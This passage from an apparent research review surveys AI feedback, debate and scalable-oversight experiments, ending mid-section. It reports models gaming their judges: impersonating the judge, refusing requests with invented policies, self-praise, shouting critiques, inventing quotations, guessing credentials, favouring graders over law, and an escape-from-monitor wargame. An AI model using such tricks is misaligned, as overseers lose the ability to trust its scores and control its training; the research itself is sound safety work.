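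Feng and colleagues offer some indirect evidence on the question about reinforcement learning. Their method derives the student's reward from the two versions of the small model, and a higher reward did not reliably mean better mathematics. If the student strayed into text to which both versions assigned low probability, the comparison between them became mostly noise. Training on longer responses made this worse. After the same number of steps, students trained on responses of up to 6,000 tokens (word fragments) scored 45.6%, against 48.8% for those limited to 2,000. During training, the researchers had to adjust the penalty for straying, because the right setting differed from one pair of models to another.

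*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) suggests that the way reward rises during training can help predict whether a model will generalise. In experiments with two families of models on mathematics, science and graph problems, training reward rose steadily for a long time in the models that generalised. Those that failed reached their maximum reward quickly, often with reasoning that did not justify their answers, and further training helped them little. Fine-tuning on worked reasoning beforehand lengthened the rise and made previously unsuccessful models generalise, whereas fine-tuning on the same questions without the reasoning did not.

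A developer can watch the reward curve without any true labels, though only after training has begun. The developer can therefore use it to decide whether to stop a run, but not to choose a method beforehand.

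## AI feedback and the evidence behind it

Many tasks have no answer key. For example, deciding whether a reply to a sensitive question is harmful takes judgement, and training one model may require hundreds of thousands of such judgements. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) gets them from another model.

Anthropic's early version of AI feedback, described in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), started with a model that was trained on human ratings to be helpful and would therefore help with almost anything.

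1. The researchers give the model a prompt meant to draw out a harmful reply, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi.
2. They show the model its own reply and one of 16 written principles, picked at random, and ask it to criticise the reply and rewrite it. They do this four times in a row.
3. They fine-tune a fresh model on the rewritten replies, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.
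4. This new model writes two replies to each prompt. A feedback model reads both, along with a principle, and gives the probability that each is the less harmful one.
5. A preference model learns to score replies from 182,831 of these AI comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.
6. The model from step 3 trains by reinforcement learning to score well with the preference model.

People wrote the principles and judged helpfulness, but they did not label any reply as harmful. The criticism in step 2 was often inaccurate or overstated, and the largest models did about as well when the researchers skipped it and asked directly for a rewrite.

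Crowdworkers held conversations in which two models answered each message, and they picked the better answer. Bai and colleagues converted 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. The models trained on AI feedback scored higher on harmlessness than those trained on human labels, and only slightly lower on helpfulness.

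The comparison was somewhat biased towards AI feedback. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer replies that explained an objection over replies that dodged the question. The rival model was trained on human labels from an earlier period, when workers simply picked the more harmless reply and so probably rewarded dodging. Part of the difference may therefore come from the change in instructions.

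### A forecast from 2022

Before training anything, Bai and colleagues tested whether models could judge which of two replies was better. They wrote 438 pairs of replies, chose the better one in each pair, and plotted how often models of different sizes agreed with them. They compared these models with preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. Larger models agreed more often, and reasoning step by step before answering improved agreement further. From the trend, they predicted that models with more than 52 billion parameters would be competitive with the preference models.

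This was a checkable forecast, and its general direction was right. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of the field, later work suggests that AI feedback can match human feedback on summarisation and dialogue at much lower cost.

A judge's size has predicted its accuracy less well than the plot implied. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested judges from the Qwen3 family on four datasets. On a deliberately tricky dataset, accuracy rose from 46.3% at 1.7 billion parameters to 61.7% at 4 billion, but only to 67.8% at 32 billion. On another, the largest judge scored 76.9% and the smallest 77.9%. A judge from a different family reached 90.0% on the tricky dataset. The best judge matched human agreement on one dataset but fell well short of it on another.

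Position bias also shrank but did not disappear. When the researchers swapped the order of the two replies, the smallest Qwen judge changed its verdict in 32% of cases, and one of the stronger judges did so in 14.7%.

All of these tests use fixed replies for which someone already knows the better answer. The 2022 forecast did not cover what happens when a model trains for a long time to get high ratings from the judge.

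### What adoption establishes

Leading companies now use AI feedback to train their models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released that September, describes post-training that aims for behaviour fitting the values in Claude's constitution. The card's overview of training does not give the share of feedback that comes from models, and Anthropic still employs crowdworkers to select preferred replies. In some of OpenAI's training of recent models, language models score transcripts and the scores feed into the reward, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

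Companies' continued use of AI feedback is good evidence that the method works in production, and no one has shown the same for debate. Companies under heavy competitive pressure would probably have dropped a reward that made their products visibly worse. They have also kept using AI feedback through several generations of larger models, so it has scaled in at least that sense.

Adoption is much weaker evidence about tasks where nobody can check the judge, because success with users mostly reflects the failures they can notice. Users complain within days if an AI judge rewards rude replies, but if it rewards code changes that look tidy and skip a permission check, the company may see satisfied customers and rising scores until somebody exploits the flaw. Production models also learn from human ratings, automated tests and other rewards, so their success does not show how much AI feedback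 contributed.

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) reports research suggesting that many of the gains from AI feedback may come from using a judge much stronger than the model in training. A company training its most capable model doesn't have a stronger judge to use, so it may not see the same gains.

### The missing theorem

No theorem comparable to the debate results supports AI feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* identifies two key questions, which are how well the AI's preferences match human judgement and how bias in those preferences affects the trained model. A guarantee would have to answer both questions for the replies that training eventually produces as well as for typical ones.

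A short calculation shows why accuracy on typical replies isn't enough. Suppose all replies deserve the same score, and the judge scores them correctly except for one type, which it overrates by b. Suppose also that training includes the usual penalty for straying from the starting point, with weight β. An optimally trained model then multiplies the odds of producing the overrated type by

e^(b/β)

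With b = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 148. If 1% of replies are of this type before training, 60% are afterwards. The judge's accuracy falls from 99% to 40%, although the judge has not changed.

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training* describes human feedback as noisy with little bias, and AI feedback as biased with little noise. Random errors do less damage than systematic ones because they tend to cancel over many labels, whereas a model trained on a consistent judge's labels readily learns the judge's mistakes.

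### Training against an AI judge

Several experiments in 2026 measured this effect directly. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school mathematics problems, using judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. Across 12 pairings of model and judge, accuracy on new problems never improved by more than four percentage points, but the judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it.

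In one pairing, a judge with 1.5 billion parameters went from accepting 68% of a smaller model's answers to accepting nearly all of them, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 9%. A judge with 7 billion parameters did better, as its acceptance rate rose from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%. One answer that this larger judge accepted had no errors until the last line, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

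As a control, Wang repeated the training with true labels. The larger of the two models gained 5.4 points, so the judge caused that model's earlier lack of progress. The smaller model showed no clear gain even with true labels. Within each family of judges, training fooled the larger ones less, which gives some support to simply using better judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* found that adding an opponent also helps.

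These experiments studied flaws the judge already had. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added known flaws instead. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on an ordinary judge's score, plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the reply had a particular feature, such as certain words or self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to do so sooner when the feature was already more common in good replies.

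The damage did not always show up in later testing. After training on instruction-following with the bonus for self-praise, the model scored 23.7 on a strict instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 after training without the bonus. But on a general benchmark scored by an AI judge, the model trained with the bonus did better, scoring 10.5 against 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge gave higher scores for the same tricks.

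### When a better judge teaches better tricks

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge that reasons before scoring would solve the problem. They used a large open model as the reference judge, trained smaller judges to agree with it, and then trained other models to score well with the smaller judges. If the method worked, the reference judge would also give those models higher scores.

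| Smaller judge | Agreement with the reference judge before use (100 = perfect) | Reference judge's scores after training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | fell as reward hacking set in |
| The same, with a written rubric for each prompt | 89.7 | fell as reward hacking set in |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned by reinforcement alone | 86.0 | stayed low, with reward hacking |
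| 4 billion, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 85.9 | rose to a high level |
| 8 billion, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 89.3 | rose to a high level |

Agreement on fixed replies barely predicted whether a judge would succeed. The judge with the highest agreement failed, and one with almost the lowest seemed to succeed. Among the judges that did not reason, larger ones delayed the hacking but did not prevent it.

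The high scores were misleading. Liu and colleagues read a sample of 100 replies from one of the high-scoring models and found the same trick throughout. The model refused the request, made up a policy that forbade it, and added a note saying that the refusal was correct. The reference judge scored these replies highly, as did GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. On a creative writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, this 8-billion-parameter model scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5. A researcher who looked only at the scores would have concluded that reasoning judges scale well.

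### Judges and models with the same blind spots

One trick can fool several judges because models tend to make similar mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models err on the same questions, after allowing for chance. AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and more capable models made more similar mistakes.

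Suppose 10% of the coding agent's changes contain a serious flaw and the judge misses 10% of such flaws in general. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, 1% of changes are flawed and get approved. If the judge misses exactly the flaws the agent tends to write, that figure rises to 10%. Testing the judge on other people's code would not show which is the case.

Asking the same judge several times helps very little. When Yang and colleagues took five votes from their smallest judge on the tricky dataset, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 48.2%. Mixing judges from different families also helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent.

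Anthropic tests whether its models have a related bias toward transcripts they are told Claude wrote. Mythos 5.1 graded such transcripts slightly more leniently, and it was the first Claude model to do so since Opus 4.7.

### Finding and repairing the failures

Practitioners can fairly reply that they expect failures like these, and that finding and fixing them is how the method improves. In the 2022 paper, for example, the model became preachy after too much training and ended many replies by assuring people that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, used all 16 principles when labelling, and kept the feedback model's probabilities from getting too close to 0 or 1. The replies improved, though the researchers judged this by reading them and gave no measurement.

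The companies have repaired larger faults since then. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that some computer-use exercises had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing passwords and other credentials, and that this behaviour had spread to other exercises. It audited all such exercises and removed the faulty ones from future runs. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a reward that favoured mentions of goblins. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and showed the same tendency to mention them. Neither account establishes that an AI judge produced the bad reward, but both show that the repair process works, and the second shows that a repair can come too late for the next model.

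Researchers may be able to find some flaws before training starts. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, reasoned that a model can learn to exploit a flaw only if it sometimes produces the bad answer and the judge sometimes accepts it. They define a flaw's exposure as

exposure = N × p × f

where N is the number of answers per training step, p is how often the model gives the bad answer, and f is how often the judge accepts it. With 256 answers per step, a bad answer that the model gives 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. One that the model gives 1% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time earns about 2.3, so the first should win even though the judge is warier of it.

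The model learned to exploit a flaw in 12 of the researchers' 36 main runs, and each time it first exploited the flaw with the highest exposure score. The judge's acceptance rate alone picked the right flaw in only six of those 12. The researchers recorded the scores before training, which makes this one of the clearest successful forecasts in the empirical style. The forecast is narrow, however, because the score predicts only which flaw the model exploits first. The model also had just 1.5 billion parameters and hardly ever gave the bad answers naturally, so the researchers had to teach it to.

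Lyu and colleagues then used a fixed rule to block one flaw in each of four runs, as a developer might. The model exploited another flaw in every run, and exposure correctly predicted which one in three of the four.

More capable models may be able to exploit a judge's flaws without first finding them by chance. OpenAI trained copies of a model on invented documents about what its graders reward. One copy's documents said that graders prefer one way of writing a loop in code and that European law requires another, and a second copy's documents said the reverse. If each copy writes loops the way its documents say graders prefer, the model is favouring the grader over the law. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) applied this test to early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run. In all three comparisons that involved a grader, the probability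 that the later version leaned further towards the grader was at least 99.7%. A model like this could act on what it has read about a judge's weaknesses, including those that an audit of its earlier answers would rate as negligible.

Fixes to a judge can also fail to generalise. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), researchers adjusted a judge's instructions until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on 15 sets of files, but it agreed 51.9% of the time on the full collection of 54 software repositories.

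Liu and colleagues knew which trick their model was using and rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to warn against it, but the trick kept working. They had found it by reading the model's responses, where anyone can see that a refusal is not the essay the user asked for. The practitioners' reply depends on somebody being able to see the fault, which the reviewer can't do when the fault is a missing permission check in 40,000 lines of code.

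## Debate tested with language models and human judges

Debate is meant to catch faults that a supervisor working alone would miss. Since 2022, researchers have tested this idea with language models and people, first by asking judges to read debates and later by training models to win them.

### Passages the judge could not see

Many early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people argue for and against the answers, first in one-turn debates and then in two-turn debates. Neither version made judges significantly more accurate.

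Results improved when only the debaters could see the passage. Julian Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debates between people beat consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer before the judge. Debates between copies of GPT-4 did not help. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that debates between language models did help in the same setting. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This was the hope in the 2018 debate paper, though Khan and colleagues called it only "weak evidence" that truth wins when both sides play perfectly.

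Hiding the passage fits one part of the theory, because the judges read a few verified quotations instead of a long text, much as the judge in doubly-efficient debate reads a few steps of a long transcript. But the reviewer of a large code change can open any file, and the difficulty is interpreting it. Debate helped less when judges could read the passage. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran debates on mathematics, coding, logic and images, mostly with nothing hidden. Debate beat consultancy but did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone, according to the summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

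### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tried to find out what separates debate's successes from its failures. A strong model solves a competitive programming problem or an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, which asks for the rule behind a set of coloured grids. A critic, played by the same model, says whether it agrees with the solution and why. After some rebuttals, a weaker judge, which can see everything, decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the first model defends its solution with no critic.

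Each judge's score is its macro-F1, which rates the judge separately on correct and incorrect solutions and averages the two. If a model is right 60.8% of the time, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of 0.378, because it never rejects a wrong solution.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1, debate against consultancy (points) | Correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking, consultancy → debate |
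|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | grid puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | grid puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | programming | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | programming | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | programming | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The last two changes are small enough to be due to chance. In the first three pairings, the share of incorrect solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many correct ones as before. Reducing wrong approvals is more useful for training than reducing wrong rejections, because approving an incorrect solution rewards its fault.

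Elasky and colleagues propose a test with two conditions: the critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims. For example, if the critic names a file with a missing permission check, the judge should open the file rather than just report that the critic has concerns. In the two failed pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less after hearing from the critic. Because neither condition was met in either pairing, the results cannot establish which one matters. Elasky and colleagues call the test a hypothesis, since it was derived from these same five pairings and has not yet been used to predict a result.

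Their follow-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), casts some doubt on the second part. The stronger Qwen judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was about 88% when the critic was right but 47% when the critic was wrong. Questions that fool the critic are probably harder, which explains some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge is mostly accepting a better classifier's answers without checking them. This is hard to reconcile with a judge that did its own checking in 98% of its correct verdicts.

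The follow-up also added mathematics problems, where the choice of baseline made a large difference. With the gpt-oss models, the judge scored 0.746 with debate, 0.682 with consultancy, and 0.750 when it read only the solution. Hearing one side lowered the judge's score, and adding the critic roughly restored it. In the three successful pairings on programming and puzzles, however, debate beat the solution-only baseline, which is the closest to ordinary AI feedback, by 15 to 19 points.

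Michael, who had led the 2023 study, objected that the follow-up's measure, macro-F1, favours judges whose verdicts are evenly split, so debate might score better just by making judges less agreeable. The convincing reply was that two judges guessing at random, with the Qwen judge's approval rates under debate and consultancy, would differ by only about one point, and that ordinary accuracy also rose by 8 to 11 points in the three successful pairings. Michael also objected that a critic who is free to agree isn't really an adversary, so the experiment tests an elaborate way of grading. Elasky and colleagues accept that description and plan to test the adversarial game as well.

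Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first message gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. According to debate theory, each extra round lets the judge settle harder questions. But these tasks probably didn't need later rounds, because a critic can prove a program wrong in one message by naming an input on which it fails.

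### People as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements about recent or unfamiliar technology for *Humans Correct Their Judgments*. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that it funded research and then lost interest. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, for three turns of up to 100 words. The judges were people recruited online who did not know the field.

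The study analysed 507 human judgments across five experiments. The main result comes from 92 people who each judged one debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before reading it to 57.6% afterwards, with 19 people changing from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. Among the 80 people who questioned a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, with 16 corrected and 18 misled. The consultant still raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, while debate raised its judges' confidence from 58 to 68.

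Debate made judges more accurate, while consultancy did not. The debate judges' final accuracy is less impressive than their improvement, because they started below 50% and random guessing would get at least 53 of 92 answers right about 9% of the time. Most of the gain came from judges who began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so most of them still chose the false statement after hearing a debater argue for the true one.

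Pooling opinions helped. Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and weighted their votes by confidence, and the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. (They formed these groups afterwards from existing answers, so the members never spoke to each other as a panel.)

Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. When the judges had no instructions about what to believe, accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 and barely changed for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, though that drop could be due to chance, and from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. The stronger models were already right about most of the facts, so debate could add little. Gemma was also right about many of them at first, but debate led it to change correct answers to wrong ones.

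All the theorems require a debate to narrow until it reaches a question the judge can answer unaided, and these debates don't reach one. In one exchange, a debater mentions that Concorde entered service in 1976, the other replies that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist, and the judge, who can't check either claim, has to decide whom to believe. Improvement under those conditions is encouraging for debate as a way of informing people, but it is weak evidence about the theorems.

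### Training with an opponent

Debate was originally proposed as a training method, and a model in training has thousands of attempts to discover what its judge will accept. In 2024, Samuel Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters through self-play on passages hidden from the judge and found that judges became more accurate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, used harder tasks with nothing hidden from the judge and compared debate directly with AI feedback.

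1. Alice, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, reasons privately and then writes a solution to a competition mathematics problem.
2. Bob, the same model with a different prompt, writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's reward is the rest.

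Alice and Bob learn together, with a fixed judge. The baseline omits Bob, which makes it ordinary AI feedback. The researchers used the true answers only to measure progress, except in one run that trained on them directly to provide an upper bound on performance.

Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% with the AI judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with true answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and true answers.

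The results after the peak matter more than the two points. Without an opponent, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments in the voice of the judge or of Bob, and by 30% of the way through training she did this in about 90% of her solutions. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With Bob present, accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without true answers can't tell when to stop training, so a method that stays near its peak accuracy is much easier to use than one that declines afterward.

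A difference in training weakens the comparison with the baseline. To keep two-player training stable, Kenton and colleagues used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained Alice, so at any given step Alice had been under less pressure to exploit the judge. Alice's accuracy had stopped rising by about 40% of the way through, and later versions did not consistently beat Bob more often than earlier ones, so Alice's training seems to have converged rather than just slowed. Slowing the baseline by the same amount would have made the test cleaner. The statistical analysis also somewhat overstates certainty because it treats several solutions to the same problem as independent.

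The researchers then weakened the judge further by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to under fifty words, so that it could hardly solve a problem itself. The weaker judge was exploited faster, but an extra round of debate could make up for this. When Alice could answer Bob's critique, the judge's verdicts started out worse than the stronger judge's had in the ordinary debate but declined at about the same rate, and Alice's accuracy was nearly as high as it had been with the stronger judge. Elasky and colleagues had found no benefit from rebuttals with judges that were not under this pressure.

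In another test, the prompt told Alice to give wrong answers. Alice complied at first, and once revealed the instruction by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training for reward soon overrode the instruction, and Alice's accuracy reached about the same peak as before. However, prompted wrong answers are a mild form of misalignment, and Kenton and colleagues leave dishonesty learned in training to later work.

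They also tried to make the judge's work easier without adding an opponent. Breaking Alice's solution into short numbered steps led to a lower peak and worse exploitation than the baseline. So did showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one, which Alice learned to exploit even faster. Small, checkable steps are central to the theory of debate, but they didn't help here without a critic to point out which step to check.

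### Critics that learn to win

Bob learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew longer, the judge sided with him on almost every problem, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Even with the limit, he used bold type and capitals and insisted that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw. With the weakened judge, he invented quotations. Kenton and colleagues think that exploiting the judge is the default result of debate training unless the rules restrain the players. However, the 150-word limit may be too short to explain a subtle error, such as one that involves twenty files.

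In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on the harder problems of a standard mathematics benchmark, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. Before the experiment, they predicted that training on true answers would do best, debate second, and consultancy worst, and accuracy followed that order. With a judge as strong as the debaters, the methods were indistinguishable because that judge classified solutions almost perfectly from the start.

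The critic learned to attack every solution. In the longer version of the debate, it first said that the solution appeared correct, then declared it incorrect in its final turn, when the other side could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps, the weak judge was rejecting far more of the correct solutions, yet the solutions continued to improve. One likely reason is that the training algorithm compares each solution's reward with the average for eight attempts at the same problem. If the critic lowers all eight rewards equally, their ranking doesn't change, and the better solutions still get higher rewards than the others.

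This success was predicted in advance, but the evidence for it is weak. It comes from a single random seed, and Wells and colleagues say they were partly aiming for a positive result and put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts.

The two training studies agree more than their headline results suggest. Both found that solutions improved when a critic was present, and that an unrestrained critic corrupted the judge. They differ in how badly the judge was corrupted, probably because Kenton and colleagues limited the critic's words after seeing what happened without a limit. Kenton and colleagues' debaters also had more left to learn, since Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems and had to work with shortened reasoning.

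It is less clear whether the critic needs to learn. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) imitates training by sampling many attempts and keeping the ones that win. For each of 28 programming, logic and formal mathematics questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each. On programming questions, picking the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this, but picking the most damaging critiques gave no significant further gain, so nearly all the improvement seemed to come from having a fixed critic.

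Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite. In their preliminary runs, debate with a fixed critic did no better than having no critic, and they consider it essential that Bob learns alongside Alice. Both findings could be right, because choosing the best of ten or twenty solutions puts only mild pressure on a critic, while a long training run gives Alice time to find whatever a fixed critic always misses. Arcadia Alignment raises this possibility itself. If it is correct, results from choosing among a few solutions are a poor guide to what happens in long training runs, at least on this point.

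### What the theorems had foreseen

The first part of Elasky and colleagues' test measures whether an assumption of the theory holds. Doubly-efficient debate requires the honest side to be able to find the faulty step. If a critic can't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones better than the judge can, it doesn't meet that requirement, and the theorem gives no reason to expect it to help.

Theory also accounts for critics that lie. In a zero-sum debate, Bob loses if Alice is right, so he has nothing to lose by inventing a flaw. The protocol tolerates this because the judge checks the step he names and finds it sound. In their commentary, the DeepMind researchers accept it for a similar reason, since they keep only Alice's first answer when the model is deployed. They compare Bob to a defence attorney, who must argue the case regardless of guilt.

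The theorems do not cover a judge who believes an invented flaw because it is written in capital letters. The oracle in the proofs gives the same answer regardless of how a question is phrased or who speaks last. Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed consistent mistakes by the judge as an open problem in 2023, so theorists knew of the gap, but nothing in the mathematics indicated that it would be the first thing to go wrong. Experimenters found the long critiques, the impersonation and the last-turn reversal by training models and reading what they wrote. These tricks are far cruder than the obfuscated arguments that theorists had worked on since the 2020 experiments with people.

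The training runs in the DeepMind study also departed from the theory by having the judge decide whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice could still have the right answer even if Bob pointed out a real flaw in her reasoning, so the judge then had to work out the problem itself. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge never has to do this because a single faulty step loses the debate. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their rule gives up some of the theoretical advantage.

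The theory also does not cover Wells and colleagues' finding that solutions can improve while verdicts get worse. The theorems connect good behaviour to correct verdicts, whereas a training algorithm may need only a correct ranking. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) starts to address the difference between winning and learning. It proves that optimising each debater's worst-case loss does not help, because in the worst case the proposer is always right and the responder loses every round whatever it does, so a lazy responder scores as well as a diligent one. Debaters that minimise regret, meaning the shortfall from what a better strategy would have earned in the same situation, make far fewer mistakes in the paper's example. Comparing eight attempts at one problem is closer in spirit to minimising regret than to minimising worst-case loss.

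None of these experiments tests the 2023 theorem's clearest prediction, that the number of human judgements per dispute stays constant as tasks get longer. The problems were all short enough for one solution and a brief critique. The experiments varied the strength of the judge and the amount of training, but the theorem predicts much less about those.

### An attempt at prover-estimator debate

Guan and Hou made the only known attempt to train models with the prover-estimator protocol. They trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, one as the prover and one as the estimator, on questions from QuALITY. Larger models stood in for the human judge. They updated the estimator after every batch and the prover after every fifth, for up to 100 batches, so that the estimator could keep adapting to the prover, as the theorem requires.

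The training failed. According to Guan and Hou, the models settled into degenerate strategies or uninformative exchanges. They attribute this to a mismatch between what the equilibrium rewards and what gradient-based training can learn, and argue that the small scale does not fully explain it.

The experiment can't establish that. The estimator was poorly suited to a protocol that consists of stating probabilities, because even before training it sometimes failed to give a valid one. The software recorded no error in those cases, so some debates appeared to have perfect estimates.

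The rules also differed from the theory in two important ways. First, Guan and Hou trained the estimator on the true answer to each subclaim, whereas in the protocol the judge answers only the last question and the estimator otherwise learns from its own inconsistencies. Second, to meet the stability requirement, they had the judge check each final claim several times and take a majority vote. This makes the judge less noisy, but it does not affect stability, which is about how much errors in the subclaims can change the main claim.

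A better test would use models as capable as those in the DeepMind study. Jonah Brown-Cohen co-wrote both that study and the prover-estimator paper, but he and his colleagues chose to train models on the simpler game, which consists of a solution, a short critique and a vote.

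## Formulas that forecast how well oversight will work

Training debaters takes a lot of computing power, and the outcome can depend on details such as a word limit. A formula that predicted the outcome would save much of this work. Some researchers run many contests between models that take little computing power, fit curves to the results, and extend the curves to stronger models. Others start from a simplified mathematical model of training and derive how much a student can learn from a flawed teacher.

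### Guards and Houdinis

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch or contain the other player, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. Fourteen language models (thirteen in two of the games) took both roles and played one another. From the results, the researchers calculated two Elo scores for each model, one as a Guard and one as a Houdini. A Guard with score G beats a Houdini with score H with probability

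1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

so equal scores give even chances, and a Guard 400 points behind wins one game in eleven.

They then compared these scores with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. They expected the plot to be a line with three parts. Below some ability g₁, a model cannot really play the game, and its score is flat. Between g₁ and g₂, the score rises by α points for each point of general ability. Above g₂, the model already plays as well as anyone can, and the score is flat again.

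They checked this shape with a counting game in which players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Each model wrote a program to play the game. The scores showed both plateaus, and the upper one began where models found the perfect strategy.

The four oversight games are more complicated. In Mafia, villagers (the Guards) talk and vote to expose one secret killer. In debate, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are Houdinis. In backdoor code, the Houdini alters a program so that it passes its tests but fails on one chosen input, and the Guard inspects the code. In wargames, the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, the Guard plays its monitor, and a third model narrates events and decides whether the AI escaped.

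### Overseeing in several steps

If a weak model cannot oversee a very strong one directly, it might oversee a slightly stronger model, which could then oversee the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose a game favours Guards by 400 points, so that a Guard beats a Houdini of equal general ability 91% of the time, and each point of general ability adds one point in either role. If the target is 800 points above the first Guard, overseeing it in one step works 9% of the time. Splitting the gap into four steps of 200 points raises this to 33%, because each step works 76% of the time and all four must work. Five smaller steps do slightly worse, because the extra step adds another chance to fail. When a game favours the Houdini at equal ability, a single step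 seems to be best.

The table gives the estimated success rates for a target 400 points above the first Guard, with the best number of steps.

| Game | As general ability rises | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Guards improve, Houdinis stay level | 51.7% |
| Mafia | both improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | both improve, Houdinis faster but from a lower start | 10.0% |
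| Wargames | Guards improve, Houdinis stay nearly level | 9.4% |

The estimated success rate for debate is less than two points above chance, since a judge who flips a coin is right 50% of the time. It is far higher than the rates for the other games, but a player who acts at random in those almost never wins. In wargames, stronger Houdinis hardly did better, so the low success rate seems to come mostly from how hard the game is for the first Guard, and only a little from the capability gap.

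### How far the lines can be extended

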